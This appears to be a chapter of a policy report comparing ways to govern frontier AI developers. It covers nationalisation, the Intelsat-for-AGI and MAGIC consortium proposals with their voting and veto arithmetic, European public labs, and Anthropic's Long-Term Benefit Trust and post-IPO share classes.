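A national project modeled on the Manhattan Project would bring the leading researchers and computers under government control. *The Manhattan Project Mindset* (Gibbons, 2026) notes that in 2024 an official American commission on relations with China recommended "a Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire advanced AI before anyone else. In February 2025 the energy secretary, Chris Wright, called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2".

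Security is one reason to want such a project. A government can vet everyone involved, guard the buildings and prosecute leaks, which matters if thieves could use a stolen model to attack hospitals or banks. A single chain of command would also help in case 1, because one order could halt all the work, and no domestic rival would be waiting to release a similar model. But a government could get much of this from a company by vetting AGI Corp's staff and refusing to license anyone else.

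Everyone bears the risk of advanced AI, so elected leaders have a better claim than company founders to decide how much risk to accept. Ackerman (2026) argues in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* that a weapon of mass destruction can't be left to oligarchs.

Public ownership can be civilian. Schneier and Sanders (2026) propose in *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* that the government take over the two companies if investors abandon them. National laboratories overseen by Congress would design the models, and local or regional public bodies would run the data centres like water or electricity utilities. The laboratories would aim for useful AI rather than AGI, which would remove much of the reason to race. Schneier and Sanders cite public AI laboratories in Switzerland, Spain and Singapore as precedents, though none is known to work at the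 frontier.

Staffing could be a serious problem for public laboratories. Schneier and Sanders would set pay at civil service levels and let dissatisfied employees leave. In *The National Security Case for Public AI*, Lockwood criticises another public AI plan for assuming that cheaper, mission-driven staff exist, and says government can't build such systems without private partners. If the best researchers moved to private or foreign competitors, the public laboratories would fall behind and have no control over those competitors.

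### The case against it

A national project would alarm other governments. Chinese analysts already see American companies' work with the military and intelligence services as a sign that the companies' safety commitments will give way to national security, according to The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* American analysts often assume that Beijing already controls its private AI companies. If each side treats the other's precautions as preparation for war, both have reason to move faster.

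Secrecy would also weaken accountability. Even the few members of Congress who knew of the Manhattan Project learned very little about it, so they could hardly question the officials in charge. That project aimed to build a weapon only the government would use, whereas the public uses AI products. Secret rules for those products would govern millions of people who could not challenge them.

The most serious objection to a national AI project is that the person in charge could misuse it. An American president can order the use of nuclear weapons without anyone else's consent and could have similar authority over the project, at a time when AGI could make coups easier. Several readers of Schneier and Sanders's essay doubted that the current administration would run AI for the public good, and one distrusted governments regardless of who led them.

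Gibbons points out that company ownership doesn't remove this danger, because the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic also make decisions on their own that could eventually harm millions of people. Some nuclear-armed countries require more than one person to authorise a launch. A national project could likewise require both the president and an independent commission to approve each release. If either could order a halt alone, this rule would slow releases but not halts.

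### Control without ownership in 2026

Governments can control a company without owning it. *Soft Nationalization* uses that term for the many policies that increase state control while leaving ownership largely private. In *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?*, Kalash (2026) includes subsidies, export controls and national-security vetoes among these policies, and concludes that the nationalisation of AI has already begun.

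A government can put pressure on an AI company without owning any of it. The clearest American example began as a contract dispute with Anthropic, which supplied its model Claude to the military but refused to let anyone use it for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. In *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?*, jhallard reports that in February 2026 the Department of War threatened to change the company's terms by using the Defense Production Act, which lets the government require companies to give its orders priority. The department then designated Anthropic a supply chain risk.

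Later the government had Anthropic temporarily restrict access to a new model, Fable 5, because officials believed users could bypass its safeguards. The Cairo Review reports that Amazon's cloud business had apparently raised the alarm, that Anthropic thought the problem too limited to justify broad restrictions, and that officials published no evidence. The episode resembles case 1, and the warning led to action, but accountability was much weaker because no settled procedure determined who could restrict the model or how the company could contest the decision. An executive order in June asked developers to give the government early access to certain models for 30 days, but compliance was voluntary and the order created no licensing system.

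The government has also considered ownership without control. *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reported in June that President Trump and Senator Bernie Sanders were both open to partial public ownership. Tech Times' *Trump Says The US Government May Take Equity Stakes In OpenAI* (2026) described a proposed fund to which OpenAI would donate shares. According to CoinGape's *Donald Trump Says US Government Might Take Stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic*, OpenAI had discussed a 5% stake and Anthropic had held no such talks. Trump pointed to the government's investment in the chipmaker Intel, where it paid $8.9 billion for about 9.9% of the shares and received no board seat.

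A stake on those terms would give taxpayers part of the profits but no say in how the company behaves. It would also give the government a financial reason to approve a profitable release that its own safety officials opposed. Alex Karp, who runs the software company Palantir, complains instead that AI companies welcome the state because they want to pass on their legal liabilities, according to Il Foglio's *Governments are no longer Big Tech’s worst nightmare* (2026). Palantir sells software to governments, so Karp has an interest in the outcome too.

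The US government has a large public-private programme, the Genesis Mission, which brings together 15 federal agencies, companies, universities and the national laboratories. The White House's *America's Super Intelligence Initiatives* describes it as a project to apply AI to science, a much narrower aim than building AGI.

The Cairo Review expects American developers to become more like arms manufacturers, with private owners, classified work and government priority in a crisis. A full government takeover would raise questions about compensation and constitutional rights that courts could not settle quickly. Pressure for one would grow if AI's abilities jumped sharply, officials discovered a training run too late, the military came to depend heavily on AI, or China made a breakthrough. China has less need to seize its companies, since it can already steer them through licences, purchasing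 and access to computers. Its leaders also have reason to worry that a formal takeover would drive researchers away.

### How the choices fare in the test cases

| | Several companies with open investment | One company with open investment | National project |
|---|---|---|---|
| Case 1: late discovery | Each company can stop its own model, but only the government can stop them all | The company or the government can stop the only domestic project | The president can halt the project at once, or order it to continue |
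| Case 2: removing the overseer | Shareholders can replace a cautious board but can't dismiss a regulator | The same, but a monopoly has more power to lobby against the regulator | The president may be able to dismiss any overseer inside the executive branch |
| Case 3: people without a vote | Foreigners can buy shares, and competition lowers prices | Foreigners can buy shares in a monopoly | Foreigners depend on the host's generosity or on a treaty |

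In case 3, a national project scores 0 for benefit unless a law or treaty gives foreigners a claim. Open investment scores 1, because only people with capital can buy a share, and the host could still take it from them. Neither gives outsiders a right to an explanation, so both score 0 for accountability in this case.

Bostrom's best argument against a national project is that open investment creates a "dual veto". Either the company or the government can stop a system from being built or released, whereas a national project needs only the government's approval. This protects the public only if neither side can force the other to agree. The Department of War's threat was an attempt to override a company's refusal. If there are several companies, the government can also switch to a less scrupulous one. A single company would be harder to replace, but it would owe its monopoly to the government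 whose orders it might need to refuse.

The dual veto is still worth having because a company can challenge an unlawful order in court, which would be much harder for an executive department. It needs a statute that names the official who may halt a release, specifies the evidence required and gives the company a quick appeal. The same statute should protect a company that refuses to build a system for surveillance or repression. A national project would need an equivalent to the company's veto, held by a body that the president can't dismiss.

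## Designing a joint international project: members, votes and vetoes

A national AI project needs a veto that the country's president can't remove, and other governments could hold that veto. Several states could pay for one project and divide control of it. They would have to agree on who joins, who pays, how to count votes, what non-members receive and what happens to rival projects. They would also have to decide who holds the model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, because anyone with a copy and enough computers can run it. The most detailed proposal is modeled on a satellite consortium from the 1960s.

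### Intelsat, the satellite precedent

The United States, several European countries, Canada, Japan and Australia founded Intelsat in 1964 to build and own a global network of communications satellites. Members invested capital and paid for the satellite service they used. In return, they received a share of the profits and free access to the technology. COMSAT, a private company set up under a 1962 American law, managed the network and hired other companies to build the satellites.

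Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) explains that Intelsat based votes on each member's expected use, estimated from telephone traffic, which gave the United States 60.1%. The agreement guaranteed it at least 50.5% however many countries joined, but on fourteen kinds of important decision it needed another 12.5% from other members. Canada, Australia and Japan together had 8.5%, so it needed some European votes. For some of these decisions, including budgets and launches, the requirement fell to 8.5% after 60 days without agreement, so the Europeans could delay a launch but not prevent it.

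These terms were temporary. The allies accepted American dominance in return for a promise to renegotiate. The permanent agreement, which took effect in 1973, capped the American share at 40%. By then Intelsat covered every continent. It later lost business to regional satellites and fibre-optic cables, and became a private company in 2001.

### Intelsat for AGI

In January 2026 the research group Forethought adapted this model in a proposal called "Intelsat for AGI". The project would aim to develop advanced AI for the benefit of all humanity while preventing destructive or destabilising uses. Forethought defines AGI as AI that can do essentially all economically useful tasks more cheaply than people can.

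The project would have nine founders. The United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand already share intelligence as the Five Eyes alliance, while the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany are essential to the supply of advanced chips. Other countries, including China, and companies worth more than $1 trillion could join later by buying shares and accepting the rules. Taiwan would not be a founder, despite its importance in chipmaking, because leaving it out might make China more willing to take part.

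The shares would be divided as follows:

- The United States would hold 52%.
- The other eight founders would hold 15% between them.
- Countries "in good standing", meaning those that keep to the project's limits on AI training, would receive 10%. Half of this would go to countries in equal amounts and half in proportion to population.
- Later members would buy the remaining 23% in stages.

Founders would pay in proportion to their shares. Forethought expects the largest training run to cost $1 trillion by the end of the decade if current trends continue. If countries in good standing received their 10% share free, the other shareholders would have to cover its cost, and the United States would pay about $578 billion of the $1 trillion.

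Every country with more than 1% of the investment would have a seat on a board of governors. Companies would share in the profits but have no votes or seats. If the eight smaller founders invested equally, each would hold about 1.9% and get a seat. If they invested in proportion to the size of their economies, New Zealand's share would be well below 1%, so it would have no seat.

The project would hire one or more companies, such as Anthropic or OpenAI, and own the models they built. It would also pay for training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than would otherwise happen. Forethought accepts that this would bring AGI sooner, because a large lead would let the project stop for months at dangerous points. That trade-off is reasonable only if the governments do stop, because otherwise the project will have brought the danger sooner.

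Half the computing power would be in the United States and half in other founding countries, and the leaders of every founding country would have access to kill switches. If the technology allows, the project would also encrypt the model weights and give each founder part of the key, so that any six of the nine could unlock the weights together. One standard method hides the key as a point on a curve that any six points determine, and gives each founder a different point on that curve. Six founders can combine their points to reconstruct the curve and find the key, but five learn nothing about it, because every possible key lies on some curve that also passes through their five points.

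This protects weights better in storage than in use. To run a model, a data centre normally has to decrypt the weights, and a government that controls the building could then try to copy them.

Members would need the project's permission to train any model with more than 10²⁷ arithmetic operations, and would have to accept inspections to confirm that the model was not becoming meaningfully able to automate AI research. Non-members would be in good standing if they verifiably observed the same limit and did not attack members. They could then buy access to some models, trade in AI products and receive part of the profits. Members would also promise not to use AI to violate these countries' sovereignty. Countries that refused the limit would lose all AI-related trade.

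The financial share would be small for most countries. If every country qualified, one with 40 million people would receive about 0.05% of the shares.

### Who can pass a decision and who can block it

Most decisions would need a simple majority of votes, with one vote per unit of equity. Major decisions would need two thirds of the votes. They include choosing the contractor, limiting the values that developers train into the AI, deploying a model, releasing its weights and amending the treaty. Forethought's summary also requires two thirds of the founders (six of nine) to agree to major decisions, but its draft treaty does not.

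Suppose that countries hold all the shares, every share carries a vote, and the eight smaller founders have equal stakes:

| Countries in favour | Votes | Founders | Ordinary decision | Major decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States alone | 52% | 1 | Passes | Fails |
| Everyone except the United States | 48% | 8 | Fails | Fails |
| United States and five other founders | 61.4% | 6 | Passes | Fails on votes |
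| All nine founders | 67% | 9 | Passes | Passes |
| United States and all non-founders | 85% | 1 | Passes | Passes only without the founder condition |

The United States can pass or block any ordinary decision alone, and can block any major one. Major decisions need two thirds of the vote. The nine founders together only just reach that, so if one objects, the others need votes from outside the group.

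The allies have a veto only with the missing condition, which lets any four founders block a major decision even if they hold only 7.5% of the votes. Without it, the United States could find enough votes among non-founders to approve a release, even if all eight smaller founders voted against it.

Nonvoting shares make the problem worse. Only 77 of every 100 shares can vote before the project sells any of the 23%, or if companies buy all of it. The United States then has 52 of 77 votes, or 67.5%, which is enough to pass a major decision alone. If the 10% reserved for countries in good standing also carries no votes, the American share of the vote rises to about 78%. A treaty should include the founder condition or fix each country's voting power separately from its equity.

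Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) argues that giving the allies a say in only a few decisions would secure most of the benefits of an international project. It also argues that leaving daily management to the United States would make the plan less bureaucratic and more acceptable to Washington.

If every country had an equal vote, about 100 small countries would each have at least 100 times as many votes per person as the United States, according to Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026). Allocating votes by population would create a different problem after AGI, because a country could gain power by rapidly adding digital citizens. Fixed voting weights would prevent this but may become unfair as populations change.

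### A laboratory on the CERN model

CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, is a looser form of cooperation. Its founders set it up in 1954 and chose Switzerland because it was neutral and accessible, according to Swissinfo's *Switzerland risks exclusion from Europe's 'CERN for AI'*. Richer members pay more, but every member has one vote on the governing council, and the laboratory publishes its results. An AI laboratory of this kind could give governments and universities expertise that is now concentrated in companies. But it would have no power to stop a company from training a dangerous model, and it could not safely publish the weights of one it built.

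In February 2025 Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, said that the European Union wanted to replicate CERN's success in AI. A Commission spokeswoman later told Swissinfo that the comparison was symbolic and that the initiative was normally for EU countries, a restriction that could exclude Switzerland, where CERN is based.

The closest result so far is the European Future AI Initiative (EFAI). Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and Poland launched it with the European Commission's support on 2 December 2026. The Élysée's *Europe Launches EFAI* (2026) promises a non-profit laboratory for open science with more than €1 billion in initial resources. Private partners, including the American chipmaker AMD, have committed €800 million over five years. The countries plan to provide 100 million hours of processor time a year.

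A consortium of states will be the EFAI laboratory's shareholder, while the laboratory will hire researchers and choose projects, according to Libnanews' *Intelligence artificielle : sept pays européens lancent le laboratoire EFAI*. Other states may join. The founders have not yet said how much computing time each will provide or which licences will cover the results. They expect work to begin in the second quarter of 2027.

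The computing time is equivalent to about 11,400 processors running all year. If each performed 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, roughly what an Nvidia H100 chip can manage in training, the annual total would be:

100 million hours × 3,600 seconds × 4 × 10¹⁴ operations = 1.4 × 10²⁶ operations

That is about a seventh of the amount at which members of Intelsat for AGI would need permission to train a model. Newer chips could do more, but the laboratory intends to divide computing time among many projects. Its planned subjects include simulation and models of the physical world, so it may produce valuable science without competing to build AGI.

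Other European programmes cover different parts of the idea. *EU supports building large-scale multilingual AI model* (Pala, 2026) reported that in June the Commission chose a consortium led by the Italian company Domyn to build an open model with more than 400 billion parameters that covers all 24 official EU languages. A separate scheme, RAISE, collects pledges of models, computing power and training for scientists, according to The Brussels Times' *EU initiative pushes AI tools for science but demands ethical research*.

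The largest programme would build up to seven "gigafactories", or very large AI data centres. Tiền Phong's *7 siêu nhà máy AI trị giá hơn 30 tỷ euro* puts the planned public funding at up to €10 billion, and governments would receive computing time in proportion to their contributions. The Commission expects to provide about half but can commit only about €1 billion now, because member states are still negotiating the next long-term budget. The first sites could open in mid-2028.

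None of these programmes gives governments joint control over frontier AI companies. They could still strengthen Europe's position in negotiations over a project like Intelsat for AGI, because countries with their own researchers and computers have an alternative to accepting American terms.

### MAGIC and the exclusive right to build

Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023), in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, proposed a closed laboratory that would be the only institution in the world permitted to develop advanced AI. Its member states would enforce a global moratorium on all other advanced AI development, but companies could still build narrow AI, which does specific tasks. The member states would support the consortium together and share the benefits equitably.

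*Taking control* (2023) proposes that MAGIC's staff hold security clearances and work in closed facilities on an isolated network. A global cap on computing power would hold back outside projects, and MAGIC would help prevent illegal ones. MAGIC's researchers would study how to control highly powerful systems.

MAGIC's worldwide monopoly would remove commercial pressure more completely than Intelsat for AGI, which binds its members and relies on trade to persuade everyone else. But it would leave no independent developer to expose MAGIC's mistakes or offer an alternative if its leaders abused their position. *Taking control* presents the consortium as a means of democratic oversight, which would be difficult to achieve if it worked in secret. Each member would at least need its own security-cleared inspectors with the right to report to a parliamentary committee.

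Hausenloy and colleagues leave aside whether a moratorium is politically feasible and what laws would enforce it. These are the hardest parts of the plan, since one capable country outside the agreement could restart the race. Their paper is more useful for describing the end state than for explaining how to reach it. The project proposed in Intelsat for AGI could start with nine countries, but it too would struggle if a capable rival accepted the loss of trade.

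### Agreeing and acting in time

Intelsat's founders negotiated their first agreement in two years, from August 1962 to August 1964, which is faster than critics of joint projects expect. Forethought attributes this speed to American urgency, a small group of negotiators and the decision to postpone difficult questions. The permanent agreement took four years from the first conference in 1969. Designers who need an agreement quickly should therefore start with a few countries and temporary terms.

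The allies had little bargaining power in 1964, because Europe could not build a rival system. They have more now, because the Dutch company ASML makes machines that advanced chip production requires. Forethought concedes that this could lengthen the talks. Even two years would be too long if fundamental advances in training arrive in 2027, as OpenAI's Pachocki thinks possible.

Once the project exists, its voting rules handle part of case 1 well. Deployment is a major decision, so a model with a newly discovered dangerous ability cannot be released until members holding two thirds of the votes approve it. Intelsat's 60-day rule would be a mistake here, because it would make a release easier to approve after members had failed to agree.

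Halting training or internal use is not on the list of major decisions, so the United States could refuse a halt with its 52%. The safety policy, which needs a two-thirds vote, could commit the project in advance to halts. The kill switches are a cruder protection, but Forethought leaves open whether one government could use them alone. If it could, any founder could threaten a shutdown to win an unrelated dispute. If all nine had to agree, the United States could block their use. Requiring four founders to agree would match the number that can block a major decision.

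### Sharing control without sharing every secret

Every additional member gives spies another target, and Forethought accepts that a joint project would be harder to secure than a national one. A participant in the online discussion of *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* suggested limiting membership, imposing strict security duties on contractors and governments, and giving founders only encrypted pieces of the weights. Member countries would also have less reason to build their own frontier models, which they might publish.

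Intelsat shared its technical information with all members, but American export rules made it difficult to obtain information from military satellite systems. AGI would have far greater military value, so the restrictions would probably be tighter. This would weaken the allies' votes, because a government that can't examine a model has to rely on the American contractor's account when it votes on deployment. Each founder should therefore have vetted specialists who can test the model on the project's premises without removing the weights.

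### China and the poorer countries

The nine founders have less than a tenth of the world's population. Forethought calls the arrangement unrepresentative and unjust to most people, but doubts that the United States would accept a more equal one. It also expects a UN-led project to make more concessions to authoritarian governments and to risk deadlock in the Security Council.

*Towards a Global Agency for Governing Artificial General Intelligence* (Bullock, 2025) explores a broader alternative, an agency with support from the UN, the engineering association IEEE, governments and companies. Even with wider membership, fair representation remains one of the ten challenges Bullock lists for the agency, along with the centralisation of power and the limits of democratic accountability.

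Forethought also gives principled reasons for a coalition of democracies. In a survey of 24 countries, 64% of respondents thought rule by a strong leader or the military would be a good way to govern, compared with 31% in the countries most likely to join. But the survey is better evidence of public opinion than of how governments would vote, and it does not justify leaving poor democracies out of the founding group.

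The other argument is that going from one ruler to 100 million represented people multiplies the number with a say by 100 million, while going from hundreds of millions to eight billion multiplies it only about tenfold. This shows why avoiding a dictatorship should come first, but it gives the billions left out no reason to accept their exclusion.

China's position is different because it could build a rival project. As a later member it could buy shares and votes, but the nine founders could outvote it on every major decision. China might reasonably see the offer as an invitation to finance an American project. Leaving China out would make negotiations easier and secrets safer, but Forethought acknowledges that including it could reduce racing and the risk of war.

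In case 3, the proposal does more for outsiders than a national project would, since they would receive some profits and a promise about their sovereignty. But they would have no independent court to enforce that promise. The threat to cut off AI-related trade also makes their consent less meaningful, because a weak country can hardly refuse, as Buchanan and Keohane argued about the World Trade Organization. An arbitration panel that the founders did not appoint, with power to award compensation from the project's profits, would give outsiders a remedy.

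### Limiting the largest payer

The United States would hold 52% of the votes despite its small share of the world's population. Forethought defends this on the grounds that the likely alternative is American control without any allied votes. The United States would have reasons to give up some control, since a joint project would spread the cost, attract foreign researchers and secure the supply of chips. The allies could also threaten to withhold chipmaking equipment or build a competing project, as European countries did when they created Airbus to compete with Boeing.

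In 1973 the United States kept its promise to accept a smaller share of Intelsat, which offers some encouragement. But the satellite network had already served its main purposes by then. AGI could instead make the largest shareholder more powerful each year, and Forethought recognises that the United States would then be less willing to trade later influence for early control.

The draft treaty requires the renegotiation to happen within five years after AGI, or by 2045 if that comes first. By then the allies might have nothing left to bargain with. It would be safer to set a date a few years after the project begins, and to let the allies withhold chips and their parts of the decryption key if the United States refuses to negotiate. They should secure both rights before they pay for the first training run.

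## Putting a company under an independent trust

Founders who want outsiders to oversee their company have the most bargaining power before they sell it. DeepMind, a London AI laboratory, tried to arrange such oversight after Google bought it in 2014. DeepMind's leaders negotiated for years for an independent legal structure because they thought that no single corporation should control very powerful AI. In May 2021 The Wall Street Journal reported that Google had ended the talks. Google needed DeepMind's scientists, but it owned the shares, so DeepMind could not change its legal structure without Google's consent.

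In 2021, the year they started the company, Anthropic's founders wrote a first version of an independent overseer into its investment documents, according to Anthropic, where later investors could read about it before buying shares. That overseer became the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a small group of outsiders with the right to choose most of the company's directors.

### How the trust works

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is a purpose trust under Delaware law, so its trustees serve a stated aim rather than particular beneficiaries. Morley, Berger and Simmerman (2023), three lawyers who helped draft the arrangement, write in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* that the trust shares the company's aim of developing and maintaining advanced AI responsibly for the long-term benefit of humanity. They know the trust's terms well but have reason to defend them. By their account, trustees must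 ensure that Anthropic combines this aim with the pursuit of profit, so a trustee who ignored shareholders altogether would breach those terms.

The trust has seats for five voting trustees, who have no financial stake in Anthropic. The company picked the first five after a year-long search. Trustees serve one-year terms and elect their own successors, though they must first consult Anthropic's directors and chief executive. Investors therefore can't fill the trust with allies. But no outsider can vote a trustee out either, so the trustees answer mainly to one another.

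Their power comes from a special share, Class T, which earns no profit but lets the trust elect and remove certain directors. In 2023 the trust could choose one of Anthropic's five directors. That number was to rise to two and then three as time passed or the company raised more money, and Anthropic promised the trust a majority within four years. The trust now fills four of the board's seven seats, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026).

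Trustees also receive advance notice of certain major board actions, which gives them time to object but no veto. They can ask Anthropic for information, but it can refuse in order to protect customers' confidential data, or if the expense or effort would be clearly unreasonable. As NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* points out, the trustees can't dismiss the chief executive either. They have to act through the directors they elect.

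That makes the trust slow in case 1, where testers find a dangerous ability ten days before a release. Suppose the warning takes two days to reach the trustees, who then need three days to decide that the board is wrong and two to find new directors. The new board meets a day later, and engineers take five days to withdraw the model, so the halt takes effect on day thirteen, three days after the release. If the trustees removed their directors before finding replacements, they could leave the other three directors in charge or the board without a quorum.

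A board that already shared the trustees' concern could order a halt as soon as it heard the warning. The trust's influence on an urgent decision therefore depends almost entirely on which directors it appointed months or years earlier.

### What the trustees have done

On 14 April 2026 Anthropic announced that the trust had appointed Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of the drug company Novartis, to the board, and that directors appointed by the trust now formed a majority. This was 17 months before the company's deadline, but the trust may have had the right to a majority since November 2024. Longterm Wiki's *Source Check* (2026), an automated reading of the charter, dates the last step of the phase-in to that month.

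The majority was short-lived, according to Ewan Kingston, a professor of business ethics who tracked the appointments in an online discussion. Jay Kreps, whom the trust had elected, left the board on 22 May, leaving three trust-elected directors on a board of six. One of the seven seats was vacant in September, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic seeks 50.1% voting control for co-founders ahead of IPO* (2026), which cited a report by The Information based on unnamed sources. The trust has a majority only if it fills all four of its seats, and with one of them empty the board can split three against three.

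Kingston also struggled to work out which directors the trust had chosen. Anthropic had mentioned the trust when it announced Kreps and Reed Hastings, a co-founder of Netflix, but not when it announced Chris Liddell, a former White House official. Another participant suggested that Anthropic might be counting Daniela Amodei, its president and the chief executive's sister, among the trust's directors. Anthropic had not officially confirmed either explanation. Companies that want credit for having independent directors should disclose who chose each of them.

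Narasimhan and Liddell sit on the board's safety and risk committee, according to *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report in The Standard. Daniela Amodei, an Anthropic executive, sits on the nominating and corporate governance committee. The Nasdaq stock exchange usually requires independent directors for that work, but it exempts companies that a single holder controls. The trust was meant to make Anthropic more independent of its owners, but its power over the board also qualifies the company for this exemption, which allows Amodei to serve on the committee.

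Of the trust's first five trustees, only the chair, Neil "Buddy" Shah, was still serving in October 2026, according to *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026). Shah runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative. The other trustees at that time were Richard Fontaine, who heads a national security think tank, Ben Bernanke, the former chairman of the Federal Reserve, and the Harvard physicist Christopher Stubbs, and one seat was empty.

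These appointments are weak evidence of what the trustees would do if a profitable launch looked dangerous. But they show that the trust can recruit prominent people who have careers outside the company and so have less to lose by opposing it.

### Who votes after the listing

Anthropic priced about 980 million shares at $83 for its IPO, and they opened at $111.50 when trading began on Nasdaq on 19 November 2026. That day the chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to take as long as necessary to make AI systems safe and wrote, "We will not bend to either business or political pressure" (quoted in Hindustan Times, *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*). Whether the company can keep that promise depends partly on who can replace its directors.

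Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the share prospectus it filed on 26 October, sets out five classes of stock:

| Class | Main holders | Claim on profits | Votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, founders and other investors | Yes | One per share |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | No | Certain limited matters only |
| F | A company owned by the seven co-founders | No | 50.1% on general matters |
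| N | Mainly business partners, including Amazon and Google | Yes | None, unless the law requires a vote |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | No | Elects and removes a majority of the board |

General matters include shareholder proposals and the election of the directors whom the trust does not choose. On these questions all the Class A shares together have 49.9% of the votes. The founders' single Class F share has the rest, however many shares Anthropic issues:

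Class F votes = Class A votes × 50.1 ÷ 49.9

If 10 billion Class A shares can vote, the Class F share carries about 10.04 billion votes. If Anthropic issues another billion Class A shares, the Class F share's votes rise to about 11.04 billion. Lichtenberg reports that founders could give away 98% of their own shares and still have a say over the Class F share. Each founder has pledged to give away 80%.

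The founders decide together how to vote the Class F share, with one vote each. Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live* notes that any four of the seven can therefore direct it. Dario Amodei can't do so alone. Libnanews' *Anthropic*, which describes the final prospectus, adds that some decisions need more than a simple majority. If the founders can't agree, the Class F share generally follows the split among Class A voters.

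The founders' control ends in stages. If fewer than three eligible founders remain for 90 consecutive days, a further 450-day period begins. When it ends, about 18 months after the process started, Anthropic takes back the Class F share without paying for it. Class A shareholders then decide general matters and elect the directors whom the trust does not choose, while the trust keeps its own seats. The board also divides into three groups with staggered three-year terms, which slows a hostile takeover.

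The change would considerably increase outside investors' power. Amazon and Google each hold a stake worth more than $100 billion at the offer price, but their Class N shares don't normally vote. These shares generally become Class A when an unaffiliated buyer acquires them. If either company sold $100 billion of Class N shares at $83 each, the sale would create about 1.2 billion new votes. While the founders hold the Class F share, such a sale only dilutes other Class A shareholders. Once the founders no longer hold it, the new votes could help decide who fills the remaining seats.

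### Could the owners remove the trust?

In case 2, owners try to remove an overseer that has just blocked a profitable model. The lost revenue would soon matter to Anthropic, which has committed about $895 billion to purchases and leases, nearly all for computing and infrastructure. Of this, $69.8 billion falls due within twelve months, slightly more than a year's revenue at the company's third-quarter rate. Anthropic had $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September, so it could survive a delay of several months, but a long halt would give investors a strong reason to look for a way around the trust.

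Before the listing, the trust's documents allowed major changes by three routes, as Morley and colleagues describe:

- The trustees and the stockholders could agree.
- The trustees and the directors could agree, until the trust gained the power to elect a majority of the board.
- A large enough supermajority of stockholders could act without the trustees.

Only the last of these is an override. Anthropic called it a failsafe and raised the required majority as the trust gained power. According to Longterm Wiki's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2026), until November 2025 the charter required either 75% of a defined part of the voting power or a combination of founders' and preferred stockholders' votes. After that, it required either 85% of the voting power or an alternative that called for 75% of the founders' voting common stock. These figures come from automated checks of the charter,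 so they are less reliable than a lawyer's reading. They also describe the old charter, and the listing created new classes of shares. Libnanews notes that Class T has its own conditions for amendment.

To see how much the Class F share changed, suppose stockholders could still abolish the trust with 75% or 85% of general votes. The founders would start with 50.1%, plus whatever Class A shares they own. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* lists holdings totaling 1.70 billion shares, including certain stock options.

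At $83 a share, a value of $1.1 trillion implies about 13.3 billion outstanding shares, but this includes Class N. Amazon, Google and Anthropic's own Public Benefit Fund appear to hold at least 3.3 billion of those nonvoting shares. That leaves at most about 10 billion in Class A. If the total is 10 billion, the founders own roughly 17% of the class, and the votes work out as follows:

| Votes needed | Class A support needed alongside the Class F share | Class A support needed from people other than founders | Possible without the founders? |
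|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 49.9% | About 33% | No |
| 85% | 69.9% | About 53% | No |

Under either threshold, outside investors could not remove the trust against the founders' wishes, even if they all voted to. The founders could not remove it alone either. They would need support from other shareholders holding about a third of Class A shares at the lower threshold and just over half at the higher one. If the threshold counted only Class A votes, outsiders could reach 75% without the founders but not 85%, because they would own about 83% of those shares. Even 75% would be harder to reach in practice, since some shareholders never vote.

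In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a commentary based on a close reading of the prospectus, Mowshowitz (2026) concludes that another coalition, the founders and employees together, can overrule the trust through the Class E shares. On the cover of the prospectus, Anthropic confirms that these shares vote on certain limited matters but doesn't name them there. The Information had reported earlier that employees would cast tie-breaking votes on some issues. Both statements are consistent with Mowshowitz's conclusion, but neither establishes it. Whether it is correct depends on the charter's conditions for changing Class T.

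If Mowshowitz is right and a simple majority is enough in each group, it would take four founders and just over half of the employees' votes to overrule the trust, even if every trustee and every public shareholder objected. It would take five founders if the company that holds the Class F share requires a two-thirds vote for such a decision, and six if it requires three quarters.

Employees could be a useful check on the founders. They know more about the models than investors do, and some have told Axios that they fear executives will choose profit over safety. But many own shares that would lose value in a long halt, and they would be judging a proposal from the founders they work for. In 2023, OpenAI staff with valuable equity joined investors in pressing for the return of the chief executive the board had dismissed, as TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI’s Mistakes*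 recounts.

Anthropic's general counsel, Brian Israel, told anxious investors and clients at the time that this could not happen at Anthropic. His assurance is hard to accept in full, because directors elected by the trust could also vote to dismiss a chief executive, and investors and staff could put the same kind of pressure on them. The trustees' lack of a financial stake would help them resist, but it would not stop engineers from leaving.

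If the trust lost its power, Anthropic would still be a public benefit corporation. Reuters reports that its directors would have to follow provisions relating to its public purpose even if someone not bound by the mission obtained the Class T stock. Benefit scores 1 in case 2 because the directors would decide how much weight to give that purpose.

The trust scores 0 on the other three tests in this case. None of the known override routes requires proof of misconduct, so a supermajority can remove the trustees' powers because they did their job well. No independent body rules on the charges before the removal takes effect, and being at risk from a model does not in itself give people a say.

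### Criticisms and replies

Fortune (2026) called the override a "kill switch". It covered an academic paper that rates Anthropic's structure above OpenAI's but denies that Anthropic has resolved the tension between mission and profit. Morley and colleagues defend the override as a safeguard for stockholders against the trustees. Their strongest argument is that the trust is new, and its founders could have made a mistake that only an outsider could correct. Without an override, five incompetent trustees could keep electing one another indefinitely. That justifies some means of removal, but it doesn't explain why the override should be usable without giving reasons.

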